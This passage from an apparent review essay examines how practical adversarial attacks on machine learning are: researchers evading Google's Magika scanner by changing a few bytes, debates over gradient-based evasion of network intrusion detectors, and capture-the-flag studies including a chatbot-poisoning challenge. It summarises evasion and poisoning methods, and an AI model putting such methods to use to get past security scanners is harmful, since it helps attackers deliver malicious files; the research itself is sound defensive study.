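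Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The team fooled it in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. That rate applies to Magika alone, but the team also got malicious files past Gmail's complete system. Google then deployed a defence that keeps some details of the model secret. Against the defended version, even an attacker with ample resources needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

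The attackers were researchers, so the study doesn't contradict the claim about real attackers. But it weakens the argument that the complexity of a real system protects the models inside it, because an extra component gave the attackers a way around the scanner. Other companies may have a similar weakness. In the 2023 access survey, 48.1% of respondents took a model from someone else and adapted it with their own data. If the original is public, an attacker can study it to find input changes that may also fool the adapted version.

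### The gradient argument in intrusion detection

The argument has also spread to research on network intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic and warn administrators about suspected attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. But the main case studies in Apruzzese and colleagues' 2022 paper concerned Facebook, phishing pages and a contest, so the citation adds no new evidence about intrusion detection.

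The stronger argument that evasion attacks are impractical is technical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) points out that an intrusion detection system sends its warnings to administrators, so an outsider never sees how it responds to a query. An intruder with enough control to read the warnings could try different kinds of traffic until one got through, without calculating an adversarial example.

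Network traffic is also harder to alter than a photograph. An attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions, and the receiving computer will probably never accept a packet with a false length in its header. The attacker has little control over some measurements, such as how many bytes the victim's computer sends back. elShehaby and Matrawy still see some practical options, including random changes to traffic and training a substitute model on similar data.

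Their own experiments still used gradients. In the study of defences, elShehaby and Matrawy used ART to attack about 2,200 neural network configurations, because a model that survives an attacker with full access should also survive a weaker one. A small network with one hidden layer and 30 input measurements did best. At the largest change they tested, attacks on it succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with more than half the time against larger networks trained on adversarial examples.

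However, elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of this success to ReLU, a component whose gradient is zero for negative inputs. This hides information that gradient attacks need but attacks using random changes do not. The small network may therefore be less robust than it seems against the attackers they consider most realistic.

### Capture-the-flag contests as training

Capture-the-flag contests are one way to give practitioners the exposure that Mink and colleagues found lacking. Kakkad and colleagues studied whether professionals and students learn from these contests.

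They first surveyed 12 professionals, found through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. Nine had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so this group had more security experience than those in the earlier surveys. Seven said they kept up with threats to machine learning, and the survey asked only them for their sources, in one sentence. Those seven named social media, blogs, news and research papers. Nobody mentioned capture-the-flag contests, though some respondents may have played in them without thinking to mention it.

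Kakkad and colleagues also report that professionals with a security education were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. The printed questionnaire doesn't support this, because the item they used to measure concern asked whether people agreed that machine learning "is essential in today's computer ecosystem".

In the second study, 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two new challenges, with 15 minutes for each. All had volunteered as security or contest enthusiasts, and about 93% had played capture-the-flag before. Nine had learned about web attacks from such contests, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning.

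In the easier challenge, players typed sentences to train a program to recognise six kinds of product, and got the flag when its confidence passed 80% for all six. Twelve students solved it. In the harder one, players had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it misclassified orders for a popular cookie. Nobody solved it, although 53% of the students said 15 minutes was enough.

Afterwards, more students agreed that contests were a good way to learn about machine learning, but slightly fewer agreed that they were a good way to learn about security. The team did not test what anyone had learned. The challenge that most students solved only required supplying useful training examples and involved no attack. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a short contest can prepare someone to test a company's model.

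### How often security teams test models

None of these studies measured how often a security team ran Counterfit, or any other attack tool, against a model. Grosse and colleagues came closest in 2022, when they included "security testing" among seven measures that respondents could tick, but they reported only how many measures people ticked, not which ones. A separate figure for security testing would still have combined attacks on models with ordinary tests of servers and passwords. The team's 2023 questionnaire had no question about security testing.

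Most respondents in both surveys also built models or prepared data. If a red team had attacked one of their models, they might have received a report without learning which tool the team used, or never have heard about the test. One professional in Kakkad and colleagues' survey recommended hiring attackers to try to break AI systems, and another suggested joint exercises with security teams, but neither is quoted as having done so.

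The clearest sign of such testing is a remark by one respondent to the 2022 survey, who had seen both poisoning and evasion during a penetration test. The published reply does not name the tool, the model or the people who ran the test.
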